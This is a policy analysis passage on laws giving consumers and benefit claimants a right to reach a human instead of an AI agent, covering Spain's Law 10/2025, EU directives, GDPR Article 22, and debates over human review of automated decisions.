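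Bank customers have lost some protection. In *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that about 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It warned that chatbots could trap people in "doom loops" and that a bank could break the law if its chatbot failed to recognise that a customer was disputing a charge. The report created no new duties. In October 2023, however, the Bureau issued an advisory opinion on an existing law that requires large banks to answer customers' requests for information about their accounts. In the Bureau's view, a bank could violate that law by making customers use a chatbot that did not understand them, or by making them wait too long for a person.

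In May 2025, under the Trump administration, the Bureau withdrew the opinion along with dozens of other guidance documents. The law that the opinion interpreted is still in force, so a bank can still violate it by ignoring such requests, but the Bureau no longer tells banks that a useless chatbot may count as ignoring them. The Bureau also never proposed its planned rule on reaching a person with a single button. Bank customers in California will therefore have to rely mainly on AB 1609, which allows a wait until the next business day. By comparison, Spain has chosen a three-minute standard for answering calls.

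## Spanish and European Union law on reaching a person

The three-minute standard comes from Spain's customer-service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025). The law took effect on 28 December 2025 and gives companies until 28 December 2026 to comply. (Its preamble mentions six months, probably left over from an earlier draft, but the binding article sets twelve.) The European Union has no rule as broad. It gives people a right to reach a person when they buy a financial product online and a weaker right when they contact an online platform, but no such right when they contact an ordinary shop.

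### Which companies Spain's law covers

Companies that supply water, gas, electricity, passenger transport, post, telecoms or financial services must comply whatever their size. A company that sells other things to consumers must comply if, in the previous year, it or its group had at least 250 employees, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. The law therefore covers much smaller companies than California's AB 1609 does. The same duties apply to foreign companies selling in Spain and to companies that pay a contractor to run their customer service.

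The law also names central government and its agencies, but its preamble limits this coverage to public services that people use as customers. It therefore covers a state-owned railway but probably not a benefits office like the one Rosa dealt with. It probably doesn't cover permanently free services either, because it applies to offers that people pay for.

An older rule in Spain's general consumer law gives customers of smaller companies some protection. It requires a business that runs customer service by phone or online to guarantee "direct personal attention", but sets no time limit.

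### Exit, authority and record

Law 10/2025 bars companies from using answering machines or similar systems as their only form of customer service. Anyone who contacts a company by phone or online can ask for a person at any point in the conversation, and the main menu must include that option. The law expressly applies this rule to chatbots. The person must reply in real time and give some identification at the start, so a promise of an email the next day would not count.

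The law is vaguer about what operators must be able to do. It requires them to have training suited to the industry, but does not plainly require that they be able to grant a refund. Two other duties partly make up for this. A dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor or a quality department during the same call, though if the transfer would take three minutes or more, the company may call back later that working day. The company must also respond to every point in a complaint and give reasons for a refusal, which rules out generic replies. It normally has 15 working days to respond, or five days for a billing dispute.

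Each complaint gets a reference number, and the customer can ask for a receipt showing the complaint's content and when the company received it. If a customer complains by phone and agrees to a recording, the company must keep the recording or a transcript at least until it has told her the outcome. Rosa had no such proof when the benefits office said it had no claim from her.

Companies must accept complaints by phone, by post, by at least one electronic route and through whatever channel the customer used to sign up. A company therefore can't close its phone line and leave its AI agent as the only route. It also can't hang up on callers for having waited too long.

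Customer service has to be open whenever the company trades. For an online business, the law defines trading hours as the time when customers can buy. Read literally, the law requires a large online shop that takes orders at 3 a.m. to have a person available then, which could be the most expensive duty in the law.

### How the law measures three minutes

The law contains two three-minute rules, and neither requires a person to answer 95% of calls.

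Article 10 requires companies to answer 95% of incoming calls, "on average", in under three minutes. A call counts as answered only if the caller can explain the problem and ask for an operator. An AI agent that picks up immediately and allows both would meet this test without any staff.

Article 8 covers requests for a person. Companies must deal with 95% of these requests, again "on average", in under three minutes, counted from when the customer makes the request. A request that an agent fails to recognise could therefore be missing from the figures.

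The words "on average" (*de media* in Spanish) make both rules ambiguous. The rules could require that 95% of people each wait less than three minutes, or that the average wait among 95% of people is less than three minutes, even if many of them wait longer.

The choice of reading makes a large difference for the earlier team of twelve employees, who receive sixty ten-minute calls an hour. By the queueing formula, about 25% of callers wait more than three minutes, so the team fails the stricter test badly. The company would need fifteen employees to pass, since fourteen would answer only 94.8% of callers within three minutes, just short of the threshold. Under the looser reading, the company can set aside the 5% of callers who wait longest, 16 minutes on average. Everyone else waits about a minute and a half on average, so the team of twelve passes easily.

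The law also doesn't specify what period the average covers. Companies evaluate their service once a year, which suggests an annual figure. A company with steady call volumes could then keep 60% of callers waiting too long in one month and still reach 95% for the year if it answered everyone on time in the other eleven months. The law doesn't specify how to count people who hang up before anyone answers, either.

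Spain's government can settle these questions by regulation. Until it does, a company can choose the interpretation that requires fewer staff, and the published figures that customers use to compare companies may measure different things.

### Accessibility, audits and fines

The law is unusually specific about people whom phone agents tend to serve badly. Companies that offer service by phone must also provide messaging and video calls suitable for people with hearing or speech difficulties, including dysarthria. Deaf customers can choose between written messages and a sign-language interpreter by video. People aged 65 or over and people with disabilities get priority on the phone line. Companies must take account of customers' digital skills and presume that someone is vulnerable if that person says so, so the customer does not have to prove it to an AI agent.

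Each year a company must measure its service against the law's standards and hire an outside auditor to check the measurements. The auditor must be accredited by Spain's national accreditation body and must verify that each measurement is within 5% of the true value. The company then publishes the audit and a description of its evaluation system on its website. Covered companies below all three size thresholds can do this every two years if they receive few complaints for their size.

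These audits could reveal long queues, which AB 1609 does not require companies to make public. They are less useful for showing whether customers got what they needed. Companies must record customer satisfaction and may survey customers only after the case is closed, but the law does not require an independent check that the problem was solved.

In a dispute, the company has to prove that it complied. This helps a customer who has no record of how long she waited, because the company's logs become the main evidence.

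The fines are the weakest part of Law 10/2025. It sets no amounts and relies on general consumer law, which treats breaches of customer-service duties as minor unless something makes them more serious. Fines for minor breaches run from €150 to €10,000, though authorities can go higher to take away illegal profits. Fines for serious breaches can reach €100,000. Three extra employees at €25 an hour, on a line open 50 hours a week, would cost about €195,000 a year. A company could therefore save more by understaffing its line than it would pay in a single fine, so deterrence depends largely on whether Spain's consumer authorities are willing to fine the same company repeatedly.

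### Weaker rules for banks and phone companies

Where an industry has its own customer-service rules, Law 10/2025 applies only to matters those rules don't cover. The law's final provisions rewrote the rules for banks and telecoms companies, leaving both industries with lighter duties.

Banks may not rely on automated systems alone and must guarantee attention from a human operator. But they only have to answer calls as soon as possible "within the technical and human means" they have, so a bank with too few staff can use the shortage to justify delays. Customers could argue that the three-minute rule on requests for a person still applies, because the banking rules set no time limit for such requests. A bank would reply that banking law already covers the subject.

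The banking rules also use "customer service" mainly to mean the department that handles complaints rather than everyday questions. Palá Laguna (2026), in *Los servicios de atención al cliente de las entidades financieras*, notes that the reform sets out a full procedure for these complaints. Customers must complain in writing, on paper or electronically, and the bank generally has a month to decide. Banks are exempt from the external audit, and they answer to financial supervisors such as the Bank of Spain.

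Telecoms companies may use automated systems as long as they guarantee personal attention "in the last instance". Their customers have no right to speak to a supervisor, and the telecoms rules set no time limit for reaching a person. This is odd, because the law's preamble describes poor customer service as especially serious in telecoms and utilities.

### The EU's partial rights

Three EU laws deal with contacting a company, and each covers a different kind of business.

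The strongest right to reach a person comes from Directive 2023/2673, which covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance, such as a loan taken out on a bank's website. If the company uses online tools such as a chatbot, a customer who asks for human intervention before signing the contract must get it. After signing, the customer has this right only "in justified cases", which the directive does not define. The person who responds must use the same language as the information the customer received before the contract. Where another EU law has rules on explaining a particular product, as with mortgages, those rules apply instead.

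EU countries had to apply the directive from 19 June 2026. Its right to human intervention covers only financial services, but news reports have made it sound broader. Wilson, in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, told Irish readers that shoppers would soon be able to request human help, and Connaught Telegraph's *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026) described a right for people shopping over the phone.

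Since February 2024, the Digital Services Act has required online intermediaries, including social networks and marketplaces, to let users contact them directly and quickly, with a choice of means that does "not solely rely on automated tools". A platform can put an AI agent first, but it also needs a route that involves people. The Act sets no maximum waiting time and doesn't guarantee a live conversation, so a staffed email address could be enough.

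The Consumer Rights Directive covers most other sales to consumers. Since May 2022, online shops have had to give customers a phone number and email address before they buy, and customers must be able to use these to reach the shop quickly and communicate efficiently. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* concludes that a chatbot cannot be a company's only contact channel in the EU. But the directive does not require a human to answer the phone, so an AI agent could do it. If the agent repeatedly misunderstood a customer, the customer would have to argue that this was not efficient communication.

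These rights concern contact. The right to have a person reconsider an automated decision, such as a refusal of credit, comes from other laws.

### A bank, a shop and a platform

Suppose Ana lives in an EU country that has applied all three laws but has no law like Spain's. The table shows what she can demand in early December 2026 and what would change if she lived in Spain after the 28 December deadline.

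| Ana's problem | EU law alone | In Spain from 28 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't understand a fee on a loan she is about to take out online | A person, before she signs | The same |
| Money has disappeared from her bank account | A person only "in justified cases" | A person at the bank's complaints service, with no clear time limit |
| A large online shop sent her a broken washing machine | A phone number and email address, but no right to a person | A person on request, under the three-minute rule |
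| A small online shop sent it | The same as for a large shop | Direct personal attention, with no time limit |
| A free social network has locked her account | A contact route that is not wholly automated, with no time limit | The same |

Under EU law alone, Ana has a clear right to reach a person before she takes out the loan, when she can still decline it. Her right is much less certain once money has gone missing, although she then needs help more urgently. Lawmakers designed the rule to ensure people understand a financial product before they buy it. It does that, but it is a poor substitute for a general right to customer service.

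Her right to reach a person is weakest with the shop. If its AI agent answers the phone but can't find her order because it has swapped her first and family names, she can write to the shop's email address. If an AI agent answers that too, no EU law clearly entitles her to a person. If she had bought the machine from a seller on a marketplace, she could contact the marketplace through a route that is not fully automated, even though the seller would owe her the refund.

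The European Commission's 2024 review of consumer law, the "Fitness Check", found that three main consumer directives were still useful but had left gaps online. Inside Privacy reports that one gap was the lack of a right, across all industries, to human contact for consumers dealing with a company's AI chatbot.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission seemed ready to act on this. Its July 2025 consultation on a new law listed customer service chatbots among the problems with digital contracts, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025).

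The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November 2026, does not appear to create the missing right to reach a person. Its explanatory memorandum lists new rules on manipulative design, influencer marketing, personalisation, practices that push people to spend more, addictive design, pricing and fairness in contracts, but does not mention contact with a person. Given the consultation, fairness in contracts would be the natural place for such a right. But the topics that the law firm William Fry lists in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) include subscriptions and ticketing, but not customer service.

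A companion directive would amend the Consumer Rights Directive, which requires companies to provide a phone number and an email address. The Commission says the companion directive is meant to simplify the rules and reduce paperwork for companies, so it is unlikely to create a new duty to employ people.

The proposal could still help some customers indirectly. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would ban any trader's online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act has a similar ban, but only for online platforms. PayPal's assistant offered four times to connect Amy Pollick to a person without doing so, and a consumer authority could argue that such a design is deceptive. The Commission could also blacklist specific designs without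 a new law, possibly including those that hide the way to reach a person.

This would stop companies from pretending to offer a person or hiding one they have. But a company that openly offered only an AI agent would not be deceiving anyone, so its customers would still need a separate right to reach a person.

Penalties would be far larger than Spain's. For some infringements that affect many EU countries, the Commission itself could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on the proposal, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the final law takes effect.

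### Rules for agents that buy things

The proposal regulates AI agents, but mainly those that make contracts for consumers. It defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions and decisions with legal effects for its user, such as buying something, without human intervention. William Fry explains that Article 26 would cover both a shop's own shopping assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops.

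When someone first uses such an agent, she would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, confirm only some, such as those above €50, or let the agent buy without asking. She could change this choice at any time. If the agent's provider had a conflict of interest, such as a commission from the seller, the agent would have to disclose it and get her confirmation, even if she had chosen to let it buy without asking.

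These rules would reduce the number of purchases that people later need to undo. They would not help someone who is already trying to return the wrong washing machine and can't get past the shop's service agent. It is less clear whether they would apply when a service agent also makes a contract, as when an airline's agent rebooks a passenger onto a more expensive flight. They might apply if the agent made the new contract on the passenger's behalf, but the airline could argue that the agent was acting for the airline. Article 26 does not cover financial services.

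Legal scholars have not settled how well the proposal would protect people who use agents. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave that question for later analysis.

### Should the right cover every company?

Consumer groups broadly support the proposal. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, published the day before the proposal, the European consumer organisation BEUC called it a much-needed tool. BEUC's director general cited difficult cancellations, unclear ticket prices and "low stock" warnings as examples of the problems. The statement does not mention the lack of a right to reach a person.

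The digital rights group EDRi is more critical. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it still leaves users too much work. A right to reach a person could have the same weakness if customers must know about it and ask in the right words. Spain reduces that risk by requiring the option to appear in the main menu.

DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, told the Commission that a new act would duplicate existing EU law, and that safeguards on human oversight were "already guaranteed" where companies use automation. But human oversight does not ensure that customers can reach a person, because a shop's staff can oversee an AI agent closely while a customer with a broken washing machine has no way to contact them.

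The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another technology trade group, makes a similar complaint about overlap. Peters (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, contrasts the proposal with the Commission's recent pledge to cut bureaucracy. Overlapping rules do burden companies, but that is also a reason to replace the present mixture with a single right. A company that sells across Europe currently has to work out which contact rule covers each product and whether a country such as Spain has added its own.

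Small companies have a stronger case against a universal right, at least if it came with Spain's time limit. Suppose a shop gets six ten-minute calls an hour. To keep the share of callers who wait more than three minutes under 5%, it would need three people available, each busy a third of the time. That is 30 minutes of paid staff time per call. The larger company with sixty calls an hour needs fifteen people, or 15 minutes per call, so meeting the same standard costs the shop twice as much per call.

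The real gap may be smaller, because employees at a small shop can pack orders between calls. Small shops may also be able to connect customers with someone with authority more easily, since the owner often answers the phone. A right to a callback within one working day would cost them much less than a three-minute limit and would still let Ana talk to a person about the washing machine.

Spain's exemption for smaller companies solves most of this problem, but it does not cover basic services. A family-run coach company, for example, has to meet the three-minute standard however few people it employs. Under the law, non-profits and cooperatives with fewer than 250 workers are to get adapted rules, and non-profits need not comply until the government has written those rules.

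## Rights to human review and to offline public services

Reaching a person does little good if that person cannot reopen the decision. A man refused a loan by his bank's algorithm may reach an adviser quickly but learn only that his application failed. He needs human review, while someone who cannot use an AI agent needs an offline channel. Rights to both exist in some places, but mostly in laws that were not written with AI agents in mind.

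### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known right to human review is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it applies when a decision about an individual is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects or significantly affects that person.

In *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists three situations in which organisations can still automate such decisions: the person has expressly consented, a contract with the person makes it necessary, or EU or national law authorises it. In the consent and contract cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include its own safeguards.

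EU guidance summarised in PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller* calls for a reviewer who has the authority and ability to change the decision, and who examines all the relevant data, including anything new from the person affected. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* says nobody has set out how to judge the quality of such a review. That overlooks the EU guidance, which describes what a reviewer should do but offers no way to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes.

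The EU's Court of Justice widened the reach of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without that rule, the agency could say it had made no decision, and the lender could say a person had made it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court treated Article 22 as a ban in principle, so it protects people even if they have never heard of it.

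The European Commission proposed rewriting the article in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026) objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seem to have agreed, because EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council, which represents them, had dropped the restructuring.

Regulators have read "necessary" for a contract narrowly, so a company has trouble relying on that ground if it could reasonably use a less intrusive method. *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft from the Council of the European Union, keeps a change that favours companies. Its explanatory text would allow a company to fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it, though customers would keep the right to ask for a person afterwards. White reports in *EU member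 states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council settled its position in October 2026 and that negotiations can start once the European Parliament has settled its own. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

### Britain, consumer credit and the AI Act

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they inform people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. These rules took effect in February 2026. The tighter restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

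These safeguards apply only when no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Under the new text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. An organisation therefore can't assume it is exempt just because an employee clicks a button to approve a score.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive avoids the argument over what "solely automated" means. Since 20 November 2026, national laws should give borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a lender uses automated processing to assess their ability to repay, even if an employee made the final decision. The borrower can get an explanation, respond to it and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The lender must also tell rejected applicants about their right to a human assessment. A rejected borrower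 is in a much stronger position than most people who deal with automated systems, although the lender can review the case and refuse the loan again.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the organisations that build and use AI systems. For "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits, the Act requires a trained person with authority to oversee the system. Organisations must also inform people when such a system makes or helps make a decision about them, a duty that Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* identifies as Article 26(11). The duty to oversee the system doesn't entitle an applicant to have anyone look at her own case again.

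These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for these uses as 2 December 2027. The Act's right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions is not in the postponed chapters, so it is unclear whether people can use it before then. The amendment did not postpone the duty to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. A caller in the EU should therefore already know that she is talking to a machine, but knowing this does not get her through to a person.

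### California and US federal agencies

Rules on automated decisions from California's privacy regulator take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the state's Right to Human Customer Service Act. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *AI Chatbots* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says this can include chatbots. Businesses using a chatbot covered by the rules must give notice beforehand, let consumers find out how it works, and let them opt out of its use for "significant" decisions.

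Significant decisions are those about lending and other financial services, housing, education, jobs and health care. A business can often refuse the opt-out and still automate the decision if it lets the person appeal afterwards to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn it.

Federal agencies have gone through the same change. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memo M-24-10, which required agencies to offer human consideration and a remedy where their use of AI affected people's rights. Agencies also had to let people opt out in favour of a human alternative, where practicable. Memo M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025. It still requires agencies to provide timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, when "high-impact" AI harms someone, but it drops the general opt-out. A woman whose speech the software never recognises could have opted out before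 anything went wrong, but now she has to wait for a bad decision and appeal against it.

### When the agent decides nothing

All of these rules have a gap that affects Rosa, the cleaner whose benefit claim an agent logged as an enquiry about rent. The office never refused her anything, and the table shows why she therefore probably has no right to human review, wherever she lives.

| Rule | Why Rosa's lost claim probably falls outside it |
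|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | The office made no decision about her benefit |
| UK rules | They also require a significant decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive | It covers only credit |
| EU AI Act | Its high-risk duties cover systems that assess eligibility, and an agent that takes enquiries may not do so |
| California's rules | They bind businesses, and her benefit comes from a city |
| Memo M-25-21 | It binds federal agencies, and the agent's output was not the basis for refusing her |

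A lawyer could reply that labelling the call an enquiry was itself a decision. In the SCHUFA case, the court judged the score by its practical effect rather than its name, and in practice the label affected Rosa as a refusal would have. This is a good argument, but the office would answer that nobody had assessed her claim, and Rosa would have to win in court while her rent was overdue.

Delay is just as hard to challenge. PayPal's assistant never refused Amy Pollick's refund, but kept offering to connect her to a person who did not come. Many legal systems let people take action against a public office that fails to decide an application in time, but this doesn't help Rosa because the office has no application from her. Families in Indiana who lost their benefits over a missing document at least had a denial notice and could appeal.

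Lawmakers could close part of the gap by protecting the date of first contact, as American rules already do for Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for older and disabled people with low incomes. If someone asks about the benefit by phone, the date of the call can count as her filing date, provided she completes an application within 60 days of the agency's notice about applying. Under such a rule, Rosa's call log would have saved her claim without anyone having to prove that a machine had decided anything.

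### Offline channels in France

On 3 June 2022, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, issued the most important European ruling on online-only public services. Migrants' rights groups and lawyers' organisations had challenged a 2021 decree that allowed the government to make foreigners apply for some residence permits only through a website.

The court held that the government may make an online procedure compulsory, but only if people keep normal access to the service and can effectively exercise their rights. Whether a procedure meets this test depends on its purpose and complexity, how the website works, and who has to use it. Residence permit applications are complicated, many applicants have difficulty with French or with computers, and someone whose application fails can lose the right to stay. The government therefore had to help people use the website and provide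 another route for those who still could not apply because of its design or operation. The court struck down the rules to the extent that they lacked this alternative.

This reasoning protects people whom the website fails persistently, but it leaves the government free to close a counter that others merely prefer.

France added the alternative to its immigration code in March 2023. People who cannot apply online even with help can have their application registered in person, but only after going through the official help service. In December 2024 the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, published a report about the same website that described massive infringements of users' rights. The right to an appointment did not guarantee that the website worked or that an office had staff to make appointments.

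### Brussels and Germany

In January 2024, the Brussels parliament passed an ordinance requiring public bodies in the region to make their procedures available online. After protests led by literacy groups, the final version also required them to offer help in person, by phone and by post. Residents don't have to show first that the website didn't work for them, which makes the ordinance stronger on paper than the French rule.

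The ordinance's weakness is an exception for measures that would place a disproportionate burden on the public body. Organisations that had opposed the ordinance challenged it before Belgium's Constitutional Court. They worried mainly that a small or underfunded office could use the exception to close its counter, and such offices may serve the people who need one most. As with the phone number that EU law requires online shops to provide, an AI agent could also handle the phone service unless the law requires a person to answer.

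In Germany, the digital rights group Digitalcourage launched a petition in 2024 for a constitutional right to live without *Digitalzwang*, or digital compulsion. The group wants people to have access to basic services without using a smartphone, an app or the internet. Changing the constitution requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament, which the proposal has not won.

Existing law has helped some Germans in the meantime. In July 2025 a Frankfurt court ruled under the GDPR that Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, could not make customers provide an email address or mobile number to buy its cheapest tickets, because it didn't need this data to carry a passenger. The same argument would not work for a service that needs to contact people.

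### A right not to use the internet

Legal scholars have begun to ask whether these disputes point to a general right. Dariusz Kloza's *The Right Not to Use the Internet* (2024) examines how internet use is turning from a choice into something close to a duty, and whether human rights law protects people who decline.

A freedom not to go online would mean little if every office had closed its counter, so a useful right must also oblige somebody to keep an alternative open. That costs money, and the cost per person rises as fewer people use the alternative. It is also unclear whom the right should protect. The French court was concerned with people who cannot use a website. The German campaign also defends people who can but would rather not, often because they object to being tracked. People who cannot use a website have the stronger claim, since they lose the service altogether, but making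 a clerk check whether someone can use a computer creates another barrier. Letting anyone use the counter avoids the check and probably costs little extra where the agent works well, because most people will choose the agent if it is quicker.

Shany (2023), writing about the right to a human decision, suggests judging proposals for new human rights by how advocates have justified such rights in the past, based on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. A right to offline public services does fairly well on the first two, given what happened to claimants when American offices and caseworkers disappeared, but its political support is patchy, as Germany shows.

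### Huq's case for a better machine

A clerk at an offline service counter may still rely on an algorithm, so a right to offline services does not guarantee a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) argues that people should not have a right to one. He limits his argument to decisions that governments make in large numbers and with enough past data to make predictions, such as those on welfare, hiring and bail.

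He starts with accuracy. American courts ask whether a process keeps errors across all cases to an acceptable level; they do not promise that every decision will be correct. For many predictions, software makes fewer errors than people do. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding dangerous water pipes. Under public pressure, the city went back to human judgement in 2018 and found far fewer.

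Huq takes seriously the concern that errors can fall more heavily on one race or sex. But he points out that the usual measures of fairness in error rates can't all be equal across groups at once, and that human decisions can be just as uneven and contain more errors overall.

Another argument for human review is that people have an interest in taking part in decisions about themselves, even when this does not change the result. Huq doubts that the law gives this interest much weight. Criminal defendants have a right to represent themselves, but most choose a lawyer to speak for them. On his reading, the law mainly protects the choice of who represents them.

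People also object to being judged by statistics about others. Huq illustrates the objection with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend who walks past and sees blue has better evidence, because she would have noticed if it were another color. Punishing people on statistical evidence like the owner's would not deter them, because their chance of punishment would be the same whatever they did. But Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's, and that most of these systems make predictions rather than assign blame.

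Huq thinks individuals are too scattered and too vulnerable to pressure for a right to a human to restrain powerful organisations, as some people hope it will. In Huq's view, regular audits would do more to stop officials from trusting software blindly.

He tentatively proposes "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system should not rely on flawed training data and should meet the industry's usual performance standards. He adds that using software may sometimes be kinder, because people claiming welfare often feel judged and some might find it less humiliating to deal with a machine. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* similarly concludes that people should insist on better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them, and suggests that the public may one day demand AI decisions.

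Huq's proposal is attractive for the average applicant but does much less for someone the system fails every time. That person needs a way around the system, because a service could meet every industry standard and still fail them.

Huq also limits his argument by ruling out machine decisions where there is too little data or where the decision has an ethical element, and he concludes that much of what courts do must stay with people. He was writing about systems that turn a fixed set of data into a prediction. An AI agent can respond to an excuse given in ordinary words, which weakens the complaint that machines cannot take people's reasons into account. This ability also lets organisations use software for the judgements that Huq left to humans.

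### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

A right to a human decision is worth having only if the human improves the result. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) studied 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies make matters worse by making faulty algorithms seem safe.

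Some of Green's evidence comes from experiments he ran with Yiling Chen. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they asked people online to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's score still made less accurate predictions than the algorithm did alone. They could not tell how accurate the algorithm was, and they responded to its scores differently for Black and white defendants. The participants weren't judges, so the effects could be much larger or smaller in a real court.

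Workplace procedures can add to the problem, as a plan in Nevada shows. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes how the state's unemployment agency intended to have AI draft rulings on appeals, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. Five minutes is hardly enough to read a hearing transcript. A human referee who agreed with a draft would simply sign it. Disagreeing would always be more trouble, because the referee would have to revise the draft and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy.

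People do sometimes catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, after a technical fault had made their screening tool show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even where overriding the tool needed a supervisor's approval. Unlike Green and Chen's participants, they had other information about the family.

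The value of review depends on who reviews which cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an algorithm refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and that a reviewer overturns 40% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the correct ones. If she checks every case, she fixes 40 errors and creates 45, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 105. If she checks only the cases of people who ask for a review, and 60 of the wrongly refused and 100 of the correctly refused do so, she fixes 24 errors and creates 5, so the number falls to 81.

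Review on request works better here because the people who ask are more likely to have been wronged, and they can bring facts the algorithm never had. But it misses 40 wrongly refused people who never ask, and they may be the least able to ask. A benefits office might reasonably prefer the full check, since wrongly refusing a family help with rent does more harm than paying one invalid claim.

Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and give the public a say. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the right in Article 22 has failed both to make decisions accurate and to protect dignity. He wants the law to protect human agency by means other than a person in the loop.

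### What a person can still add

Even if software is more accurate, a person may be able to do things that accuracy doesn't measure, such as making an exception. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that deciding about people involves emotional and moral considerations that are missing from the case for replacing flawed humans. Rosa's claim was late under the rules, so a perfectly accurate system would reject it. She needs an official who can decide that the rule shouldn't apply to her.

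This does require a human decision, at least for now. An agent can apply a list of approved exceptions, but discretion is meant to deal with cases that nobody put on the list. Huq accepts that some room for human judgement can help the law adapt, though he thinks other institutions could provide it. An appeals panel might, for instance, but Rosa would still be relying on people. But an official with the discretion to forgive one late claim can also favour applicants who remind her of herself.

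People also want someone to listen to them. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on the fair hearing that American law calls due process. Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it.

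Taylor needed to reach a person more than she needed a person to decide her case. Once somebody had corrected the record, either a person or a machine could have reached the right answer by applying the ordinary rules.

The last reply is that someone must answer for the outcome. A human signature does not achieve this by itself. Nevada's referee would be formally responsible for a ruling that she had five minutes to consider, which could protect the agency more than the claimant. Air Canada, by contrast, had to pay for its chatbot's mistake even though no employee had made it. Answering for an outcome therefore requires a liable organisation and a person who can explain the decision and have it reopened, but a person need not have made the original decision.

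Most people who ask for a human can get what they need from someone with access to their file and the power to send the case back. Fewer need a person to make the decision, mainly those whose case calls for an exception or a moral judgement. Reserving human decisions for them is much cheaper than having a person make every decision, and it would let reviewers spend their time on cases where they have knowledge the machine lacks.

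A right to human contact matters because organisations will otherwise ration that contact in other ways. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the human treatment that elites keep while everyone else gets automation. Her examples include premium human representation in legal services and human review of online posts for a select few. Klarna similarly promises human service as a "VIP experience". A customer with a valuable account will probably always find somebody to make an exception for her, but Rosa will find such a person only if the law requires the benefits office to provide one.

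## Auditing whether the fallback works

Even when a law or company policy entitles people like Rosa to human help, somebody still has to check that a person answers and can help. Many organisations report only their containment rate, the share of contacts that never reach a person. A high rate can mean either that the agent works well or that people give up.

### What containment hides

Suppose a service gets 100,000 contacts a month and 80,000 of them end without a handoff, so containment is 80%. An auditor phones a random 400 of those people and learns that 100 still have the problem they called about. The agent therefore probably left about a quarter of the 80,000 problems unsolved that month, or 20,000, and solved about 60,000.

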